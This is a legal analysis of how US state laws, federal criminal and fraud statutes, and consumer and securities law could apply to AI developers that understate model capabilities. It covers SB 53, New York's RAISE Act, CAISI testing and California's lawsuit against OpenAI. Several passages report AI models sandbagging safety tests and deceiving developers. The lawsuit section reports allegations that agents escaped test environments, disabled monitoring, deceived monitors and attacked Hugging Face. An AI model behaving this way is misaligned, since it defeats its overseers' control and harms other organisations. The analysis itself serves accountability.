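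If a developer left its worst result out of the summary, the state could argue that the summary was misleading, or that the developer had failed to publish a compliant document, which is a separate violation. However, the law requires only summaries, so a developer can leave out a good deal of detail without hiding anything important.

Developers may also redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could later check whether a developer had removed a security detail or an unfavorable test result.

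### Reports to the Office of Emergency Services

According to AGORA's text, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing.

These summaries may contain the earliest official account of a dangerous capability, since a company often uses its newest model for months before selling it. The law would prohibit a false summary. It requires a summary only of assessments the company has made, so a developer that avoided testing would have little to report. But the developer's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and failing to follow the framework also violates the law.

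The office must limit access to the summaries to staff who need to know, and California's public records law does not apply to them. Researchers, journalists and customers therefore cannot compare the summaries with what the company tells the public. The act lets the office pass reports of safety incidents to other authorities but has no such provision for the summaries of internal use, so it is unclear how easily a prosecutor would see one. The act also gives the office no power to test a model or demand the underlying results, whereas the European Commission can do both.

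Developers could also have a separate duty to report model sandbagging. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. A developer that discovered its model had deliberately failed an ordinary safety test might therefore have to report this, although it could argue that a test is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

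### The good-faith exception

SB 53 exempts a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believed a false report therefore has no defence if the belief was unreasonable, for example because engineers had warned that the test software was broken.

SB 53 works much like a negligence rule. The state does not have to prove that the developer intended to deceive anyone, but a developer can avoid liability by showing that it took reasonable care and believed what it wrote. The act does not specify who must prove good faith, but California courts usually place that burden on the party relying on an exception.

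The exception could cover a developer whose model had deceived it, unless earlier warnings made it unreasonable to trust the test score. Reasonableness also matters in cases of under-elicitation, where tests fail to bring out everything the model can do. Relying on weak tests may be reasonable when nobody knows a better method, but much less so when the company's own staff routinely get better performance from the model.

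The exception covers only false statements, so it does not protect a developer that fails to follow its framework, publish a compliant document or report an incident. If a developer honestly misread its framework, skipped a safeguard and then announced that it had complied, the exception might excuse the announcement, but skipping the safeguard would still have broken the law.

### Penalties and enforcement

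A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

The act has no rule for counting violations. A single instance of concealment might involve a false statement about risk, a false statement about compliance, a defective transparency report and a failure to follow the framework. If a court treated these as four violations, the maximum penalty would be $4 million. The act also leaves unclear whether the same false sentence in three documents would count as one violation or three.

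The legislature weakened these provisions shortly before passing the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes that lawmakers had made to meet opponents' concerns. They had:

- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- added the good-faith exception
- removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million
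- taken risk assessments of internally used models out of the public disclosures, leaving confidential summaries.

Removing the audits may have mattered as much for concealment as cutting the penalty did, because an auditor might have found a hidden result, while the Attorney General usually needs a reason to investigate.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that even the revised penalty of $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The act contains no such period. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that without it, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

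The committee described the final penalties as much more lenient than those in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeat offences. Those penalties were for models that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so they are not directly comparable to penalties for a false statement.

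SB 53 gives the Attorney General no special power to inspect a model, but he can use his general investigative powers. In autumn 2026 he used them to subpoena OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He may also learn of a false statement from an employee, since SB 53 protects some staff who report violations.

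### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made an early public allegation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under the framework. Nolan reported in Fortune that the framework required safeguards for such models against behaviour such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities.

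OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently over long periods. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It said, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

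The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, and that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also disagreed with OpenAI's reading and wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

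The dispute was partly about capability. OpenAI read its framework to mean that the extra safeguards were unnecessary if the model was found to lack long-range autonomy. That reading would give a developer a reason to understate the model's autonomy, but the allegation included no evidence that OpenAI had done so or had hidden a test result. If the Attorney General had brought a case over OpenAI's statements, the company could have relied on the good-faith exception by pointing to its tests, its experts and the ambiguous wording.

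The exception does not apply to a claim that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, so that claim would have been harder to answer in this way. The court would have had to decide what the framework required. SB 53 does not settle whether a developer can choose the more convenient reading of an ambiguous promise, or clarify the promise in the same document that announces a model.

The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Four non-profits sued five AI developers under the unfair competition law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of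 the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not have sued for penalties under SB 53.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, applies to the same developers and kinds of risk as SB 53. It requires a more detailed framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

New York's legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that reduced the maximum to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that repeatedly concealed capabilities could still face a higher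 penalty per violation in New York than in California.

The 2025 version of New York's act barred large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about their safety documents. This wording is narrower than SB 53's because New York would have to prove that the developer knew its statement was false, so a careless false statement would not violate it. It is broader in expressly covering omissions, so a developer that knowingly left out a damaging result would find it harder to argue that it had made no false statement. The later amendments rewrote much of the act on California's model, so a lawyer has to check any argument based on the 2025 wording against the amended text.

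### Illinois's SB 315 and independent audits

Illinois's SB 315 resembles California's SB 53 but adds the independent audits that California dropped. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the findings. The auditor must also understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer.

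The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and whether it published the required reports on its models. The audit report must explain any material departures from these requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test the models or judge whether they are safe.

Such an audit could expose some forms of concealment. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so an auditor comparing the test records with a published summary might notice a missing result. But if the developer followed its own framework and still tested the model weakly, the auditor could find full compliance even though the model was much more capable than reported. An auditor might also miss a test that the developer left unrecorded or kept out of the files.

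Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, and the Attorney General can ask to see it. Developers can require auditors to work on their premises, sign confidentiality agreements and accept limits on copying. These measures protect sensitive information, but they make it harder for anyone else to check the auditor's work.

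From January 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state before operating a frontier model in Illinois. If it operates without one or submits false information, the state can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day. At that rate, the penalties would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

California took up AI auditing again in 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 deals with independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 deals with the registration and conduct of AI auditors. Such laws can make audits more trustworthy, but they help expose concealment only if a developer must undergo an audit or chooses to.

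### How federal law could displace the state laws

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. A court can also find a conflict if nobody can comply with both laws, or if the state law obstructs a federal purpose. A ban on false statements rarely creates such a conflict, since federal law seldom requires a company to mislead anyone. The main threat to these state laws is therefore that Congress could expressly bar them.

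SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a court struck down one part of the act, the rest could remain in force.

SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent or stricter federal standards for reporting safety incidents. A developer could then follow the federal standard, and breaking it would violate the act. This option does not apply to the ban on false statements.

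Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to limit state AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes two attempts in 2025: a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and a provision in the annual defence bill. Neither became law. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws, but a federal agency can override state law only within the powers that Congress has given it.

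In September 2026, a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including California's, urged Congress to immediately regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Department of Justice. They could support federal rules and still oppose a law that prevented states from enforcing their own.

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026 would impose federal penalties of up to $1 million a day and preempt state law for three years. Another draft federal bill, attributed to Anthropic, has circulated. Both were still drafts in December 2026, so neither prevents California from enforcing SB 53 or the New York and Illinois laws from taking effect in January.

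If a false report stayed uncorrected for 30 days and each day counted, a daily penalty could reach $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of California's SB 53. But the higher maximum would help against concealment only if the federal law also banned the false statement and gave someone the power to investigate it. If Congress preempted the state bans without replacing them, a developer that lied about catastrophic risk would face only general laws against fraud and deception.

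Concealment may also go undiscovered for longer than the three-year limit. If a state discovered in the fourth year that a developer had lied in the second, its ability to impose a penalty would depend on whether Congress had only suspended enforcement of the state laws or had made them inapplicable to anything developers did during the three years.

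## False statements to US federal agencies and government buyers

Existing laws against false statements, obstruction and fraud apply to anyone who deals with the US government, including a company that wasn't required to provide any information. No federal statute specifically bans a developer from misleading the government about what an AI model can do, and federal testing of the most advanced models is largely voluntary.

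### Voluntary federal testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do when they don't refuse.

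CAISI is small and has become less open. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had a budget of $10 million a year and had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders could no longer compare its findings with a developer's claims.

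A second arrangement comes from the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, which directed federal agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

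Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished the framework for these reviews on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public therefore could not tell which questions developers had to answer, or whether anyone had to certify the answers.

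The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities, set up internal oversight teams, work with outside auditors and have a board committee supervise the results. The accord does not appoint a common government auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

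On 3 December the signatories agreed on dates for some of these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

Congress could make testing compulsory. A bill introduced on 10 November would require developers to give the NSA their most powerful models and information about safety tests before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with emergency shutdowns, and the FRONTIER Act deals with audits and incident reports. Both were still pending in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

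### The crime of making a false statement

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to lie to the federal government, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison in most cases. Prosecutors can charge individual employees as well as the company. They must prove four things beyond reasonable doubt:

- The defendant made a false statement.
- The statement was material.
- The defendant acted knowingly and wilfully.
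- The matter was within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government.

The law applies even if the defendant had no duty to answer. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal investigators asked a union official whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers the union represented. He could have declined to answer, but he falsely said no. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and refused to make an exception for simple denials of guilt. Similarly, a developer can decline to join CAISI's testing programme, but the law forbids it from lying if it takes part.

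Suppose a developer's own tests showed that its model could break into a hardened computer system without human help, but the developer told CAISI that the model had failed every such test.

**Falsity.** This statement is plainly false, but a more careful one might not be. The developer could report an accurate low score from a weak test and leave out the higher score from a better one. Courts have generally held that a literally true answer is not a false statement, even if it misleads. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a similar statute, on false statements to banks and their regulators, does not cover statements that are misleading but true. The EU's AI Act expressly covers misleading and incomplete information, so an answer could be punishable under it even if it is lawful in the US.

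If CAISI asks "How did the model perform?", a developer can therefore answer selectively without saying anything false. That is much harder if CAISI asks for the model's highest score in any test, with any tools.

A developer could also lie about the model it hands over. It would be making a false statement if it gave CAISI a weakened version and described it as the one it planned to release, or if it claimed to have removed safeguards that were still making the model refuse requests.

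The statement must be **material**, meaning that it was capable of influencing an agency's decision, whether or not it did. A developer might argue that a test result is not material because CAISI cannot block a release and so has no decision for the result to influence.

That argument is weak, because federal officials have made decisions about specific models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from public use worldwide, and the government lifted the controls fully on 30 June. That month the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations. Both cases suggest that information about a model's dangers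 can affect what the government does, though neither involved an understated test result.

Materiality would be easiest to prove under the June executive order, because the order requires the NSA director to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities cross a threshold. The threshold is classified, so a developer may not know how far it would have to understate a score to stay below it. Lying about the score could be material even if the true score was well below the threshold, because the decision depends on that kind of information.

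A person is guilty under section 1001 only if they knew that the statement was false. The Justice Department also accepts that "wilfully" requires knowing that the conduct was unlawful, though not knowing the particular statute. Honest mistakes and carelessness are not crimes under this section, so an engineer who reported a low score without knowing that the test software was broken would not be guilty.

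**Federal jurisdiction.** In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court interpreted the jurisdiction requirement broadly to cover an agency's official functions, even when the agency has no power to make a binding decision. CAISI's testing very probably qualifies, because the Commerce Secretary has assigned CAISI that work. A false statement to CAISI is a statement to the Commerce Department, even though CAISI lacks permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in May.

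The requirement is harder to meet when a developer lies to a private evaluator. Courts have applied section 1001 to statements made to private organisations when those statements affected a federal agency's work, for example because the agency relied on them. It is unclear whether statements to the accord's auditors will affect an agency's work. According to the Associated Press, the administration had not explained by November how it would monitor the companies. The audit reports may never reach an agency.

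If a signatory falsely told the White House that it had hired an auditor, section 1001 could apply directly. A company that merely missed the December deadline would have made a false statement only if it had never intended to keep its promise.

### When silence counts as concealment

Section 1001 also applies to a person who "falsifies, conceals, or covers up by any trick, scheme, or device a material fact". Courts generally require prosecutors to show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact, so a developer that hides its worst test result would generally not violate this provision unless it had a duty to disclose that result.

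*United States v. Safavian* (2008) shows how much this limits the offence. David Safavian, a federal official, asked his agency's ethics office whether he could go on a golf trip with the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, and prosecutors accused him of leaving out relevant facts. A federal appeals court overturned his convictions for concealment, holding that asking the government for advice, or answering its questions, does not create a duty to disclose everything relevant.

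A developer that volunteers some test results to CAISI is in much the same position. A duty to disclose the rest would have to come from another source, such as a statute, a regulation or a government form that asks for the information. A clause in a testing agreement might create one, but a court could decide that breaking a contract is not enough for a crime. CAISI's announcement says the agreements support information-sharing and does not mention a duty to hand over every result.

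Federal law provides few such duties at present. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) described incident reporting as "almost entirely voluntary" and argued that OpenAI might not have been legally required to disclose its models' attack on Hugging Face, even under the state laws. In October the administration's new task force on AI told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That instruction does not have the force of a statute, and prosecutors would struggle to base a criminal charge on it alone.

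The bill requiring NSA reviews would change this. If developers had to hand over information about their safety tests, leaving out a damaging result could be criminal concealment even if everything they submitted was true.

### Altered records and obstruction

A developer that changes its records to support a false report risks a much longer sentence. Section 1519 of Title 18 makes it a crime to knowingly alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record with intent to obstruct or influence a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The statute can apply even if no investigation is under way, because it also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter.

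For example, an employee who deletes the log of a successful cyberattack test before the company sends its files to CAISI could violate section 1519 if they did it to influence CAISI's evaluation. Routine deletion to save storage space would not violate it, because the employee would lack that intent. Prosecutors may find such a case easier than one about a false statement, since they would have to prove only that someone tampered with the record to influence the evaluation, not what the model could really do.

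It is less clear whether section 1519 covers a developer that keeps a record intact but does not mention it. The statute includes the word "conceals", but a developer with no duty to hand over the record could argue that declining to volunteer it is not concealment.

Section 1505 makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a pending proceeding before a federal agency or an inquiry by Congress, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and the legal definition includes making a misleading statement and withholding information. Section 1505 can therefore cover some half-truths that section 1001 does not.

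Its main limit is that it requires a proceeding. Courts usually look for an agency with some power to compel evidence, make rules or decide cases, so a voluntary CAISI test probably does not qualify. A congressional investigation does qualify. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and plan investigations that cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A developer that repeated an old, false capability report to a committee running one of these investigations could therefore commit a new offence.

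### Models sold to the government

The False Claims Act is a civil law against cheating the government out of money. The Justice Department can sue under it, and so can private people on the government's behalf. A typical case has four elements:

- a claim for payment, such as an invoice for access to a model
- something false or fraudulent about the claim, or a false statement that supports it
- knowledge, which includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance of the truth
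- materiality to the government's decision to pay.

A developer that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, which in 2025 ranged from about $14,000 to $28,600. The government must meet the ordinary civil standard of proof and does not need to show a specific intent to defraud. But lying to CAISI in an unpaid test does not break this law by itself, because the developer has not asked for any money.

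Concealment could be linked to payment if the contract requires the developer to certify that it has disclosed all known dangerous capabilities. If the developer won the contract by lying about the model, every later invoice could also be a false claim. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that an invoice can be false even without an express certification, if it makes specific statements about the goods or services and omits a violation that makes those statements misleading.

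*Escobar* also set a demanding test for materiality. A requirement is not material merely because the contract calls it a condition of payment. If the government knows about a violation and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. A developer could use this defence if the buyer had learned of the hidden capability from CAISI and kept using the model.

A law about financial loss is awkward to apply when a seller understates what its model can do, since a buyer who gets a more capable model than advertised may seem to have gained. The government would have to show that the undisclosed capability made the product worth less to it. It could plausibly show this for an agent that can break out of its restrictions and attack other systems, because an agency might need to pay for extra security or stop using the agent.

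If an agency paid $10 million for a model that was worth only $8 million to it because of the hidden danger, the loss would be $2 million and the triple damages $6 million. If the agency could not safely use the model at all, the damages could reach $30 million. The damages would be tiny if the developer had charged almost nothing for the model. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for many federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year.

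Cybersecurity cases are the closest precedent. In July 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it sold federal agencies machines with software vulnerabilities and misrepresented the machines' security. The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws. The case settled, so no court ruled on that argument. A similar case against an AI developer would be strongest if the contract included a specific promise about safety or testing.

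### Cases so far

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known prosecution or False Claims Act suit against an AI developer for understating a model's capabilities. Private suits under the Act begin under seal and often stay sealed for more than a year, so one could exist without the public knowing.

The criminal case against Boeing over the 737 MAX is a useful comparison for AI. Two Boeing pilots learned that MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down, operated in a wider range of conditions than they had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and they did not correct their account. The FAA left MCAS out of a report that determined pilot training, and airlines' manuals did not mention the software. Boeing had wanted to avoid more expensive training requirements, much as an AI developer might want to avoid a delayed release.

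Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, a separate offence that covers agreements to obstruct an agency's work by deceit. Boeing admitted the facts in a 2021 settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A court dismissed the charge in 2025 after a further agreement. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of related fraud charges in 2022. The FAA had the legal power to set training requirements, so Boeing's deception affected a decision that the agency was bound to make. CAISI's test is voluntary, so a prosecutor in a case about it would first have to persuade a jury that the test mattered.

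## Misleading the public, customers and investors

Developers make many of their claims about a model in public, through system cards, safety reports, advertisements and, if they sell shares, prospectuses. A misleading claim can break US laws that protect consumers and investors, even if no government agency asked the developer to make it. It can also break a promise to a customer.

| Route | Who may sue | What they must show | What they can win |
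|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission | A material statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers | An order to stop, and sometimes money for consumers |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The Attorney General and some local prosecutors; private claimants who lost money or property | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | An injunction and restitution; for the state, also penalties and disgorgement |
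| Rule 10b-5 | The Securities and Exchange Commission; investors who bought or sold | A materially false or misleading statement, made with scienter, in connection with a trade; investors must also show reliance and loss | Damages for investors; penalties, disgorgement and bans on executives for the Commission |
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | Investors who bought shares issued under a registration statement | A material falsehood or omission in that statement | The fall in the shares' value, measured from no more than the offering price |
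| Contract | The customer | A broken promise and a resulting loss | Damages, within any limits in the contract |

### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and to affect what they buy or how they use a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was actually deceived.

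This test covers half-truths, unlike the federal crime of making a false statement. A developer that published only its lowest scores could deceive consumers even if every figure was correct.

Materiality is harder to establish. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes probably did not choose it based on whether it can design a pathogen. A company that lets an AI agent work on its computer systems has much more reason to care whether the agent can break out of its restrictions. The FTC has treated businesses as consumers in past cases.

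The FTC's AI cases have mostly involved exaggeration. In 2024, for example, it acted against DoNotPay for advertising its chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer. The FTC's 2016 suit against Volkswagen is a closer precedent for a hidden danger. Volkswagen had advertised diesel cars as clean when their software reduced emissions only during official tests. The settlement provided up to $10 billion for owners, who had paid for a quality their cars lacked. Buyers of an AI model that is more capable than advertised would find it harder to show a loss.

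The FTC can often get only an order banning further deception. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not go straight to court to recover consumers' money under one part of the Act. The FTC can still seek money through a slower procedure if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that breaks an FTC order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Consumers cannot sue under section 5 themselves.

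### The FTC inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reported that the inquiry relies on the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices. An unnamed FTC official said the agency was not telling the companies to stop their work.

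Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cited an Axios report that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The FTC also planned to demand information from METR, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*.

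None of these reports mentions understated test results. The demands could still produce evidence of them, because the FTC could compare internal incident reports, which describe what a model did, with the system card. METR may hold results that a developer never published. By 1 October the FTC had not indicated whether it had found a violation or what action might follow (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

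### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". Any one of the three is enough.

A practice is fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to prove intent, or that a particular person relied on the statement and lost money. A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it breaks almost any other law, so the state could base a UCL claim on a false statement that SB 53 bans. It could also claim that the same statement is fraudulent, and SB 53's good-faith exception might not protect the developer against that claim.

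Private claimants have a harder task because they must have lost money or property as a result of the practice and, in a deception case, must usually show that they relied on the statement. A person whom the model put in danger but who lost no money or property would not qualify. A business might qualify if it would not have paid for an agent had it known what the agent could do.

The maximum penalty under the UCL is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but a court may find many violations. California sued Johnson & Johnson for failing to disclose serious risks of its pelvic mesh implants in marketing and instructions. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million under the UCL and a related advertising law, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The count was based largely on the number of misleading documents the company had circulated.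 A false system card might count once for each customer who received it, although no court has decided how to count the readers of a web page.

### California v. OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations.

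According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also alleges that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

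The main alleged misstatement is about supervision. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight, but Bonta alleged that it ignored or missed signs of agents escaping before the July attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quoted Bonta as claiming that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

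The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The number comes from OpenAI's own reports, and International Business Times UK cautioned that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office accused the company of obstructing the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. It said OpenAI had left "detailed questions" about the incidents unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

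The state wants the court to:

- order OpenAI to change its practices
- make it return money or property that it gained through unfair competition
- make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct
- impose $2,500 for each violation on each defendant.

The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. A large penalty would require the court to count many misleading statements, or many people who received them, as separate violations.

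News reports on the case mention no separate claim under SB 53. The state could still use a breach of that law to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful under the UCL. The UCL may suit this case better because it covers statements about safety in general.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with the Attorney General's office.

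The case is mainly about unsafe testing and false reassurance. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and notes that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings make the attack look foreseeable, but they are hard to reconcile with any claim that OpenAI hid what its models could do.

The 80 incidents come closest to capability concealment. An agent that escapes from a test environment has shown it can do so, and a company that discloses only some escapes may make its models look less capable than they are. The state would still have to connect the undisclosed incidents to something OpenAI published. Under the UCL, an omission is generally deceptive only if it contradicts what the company said or the company had a duty to disclose the fact.

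### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days earlier, on 12 November, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns Grok's developer) in the same court under the UCL. Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund brought the case together with the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative.

The plaintiffs, who are not asking for money, argue that the companies are acting against California's public policy of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. They want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's current best, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The injunction would also stop work on AI that improves itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups,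 Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models (HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*). This could give them the right to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the UCL's requirement of lost money or property by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the time isn't spent merely on preparing the lawsuit. A group that had spent months correcting a developer's false safety report might make the same argument.

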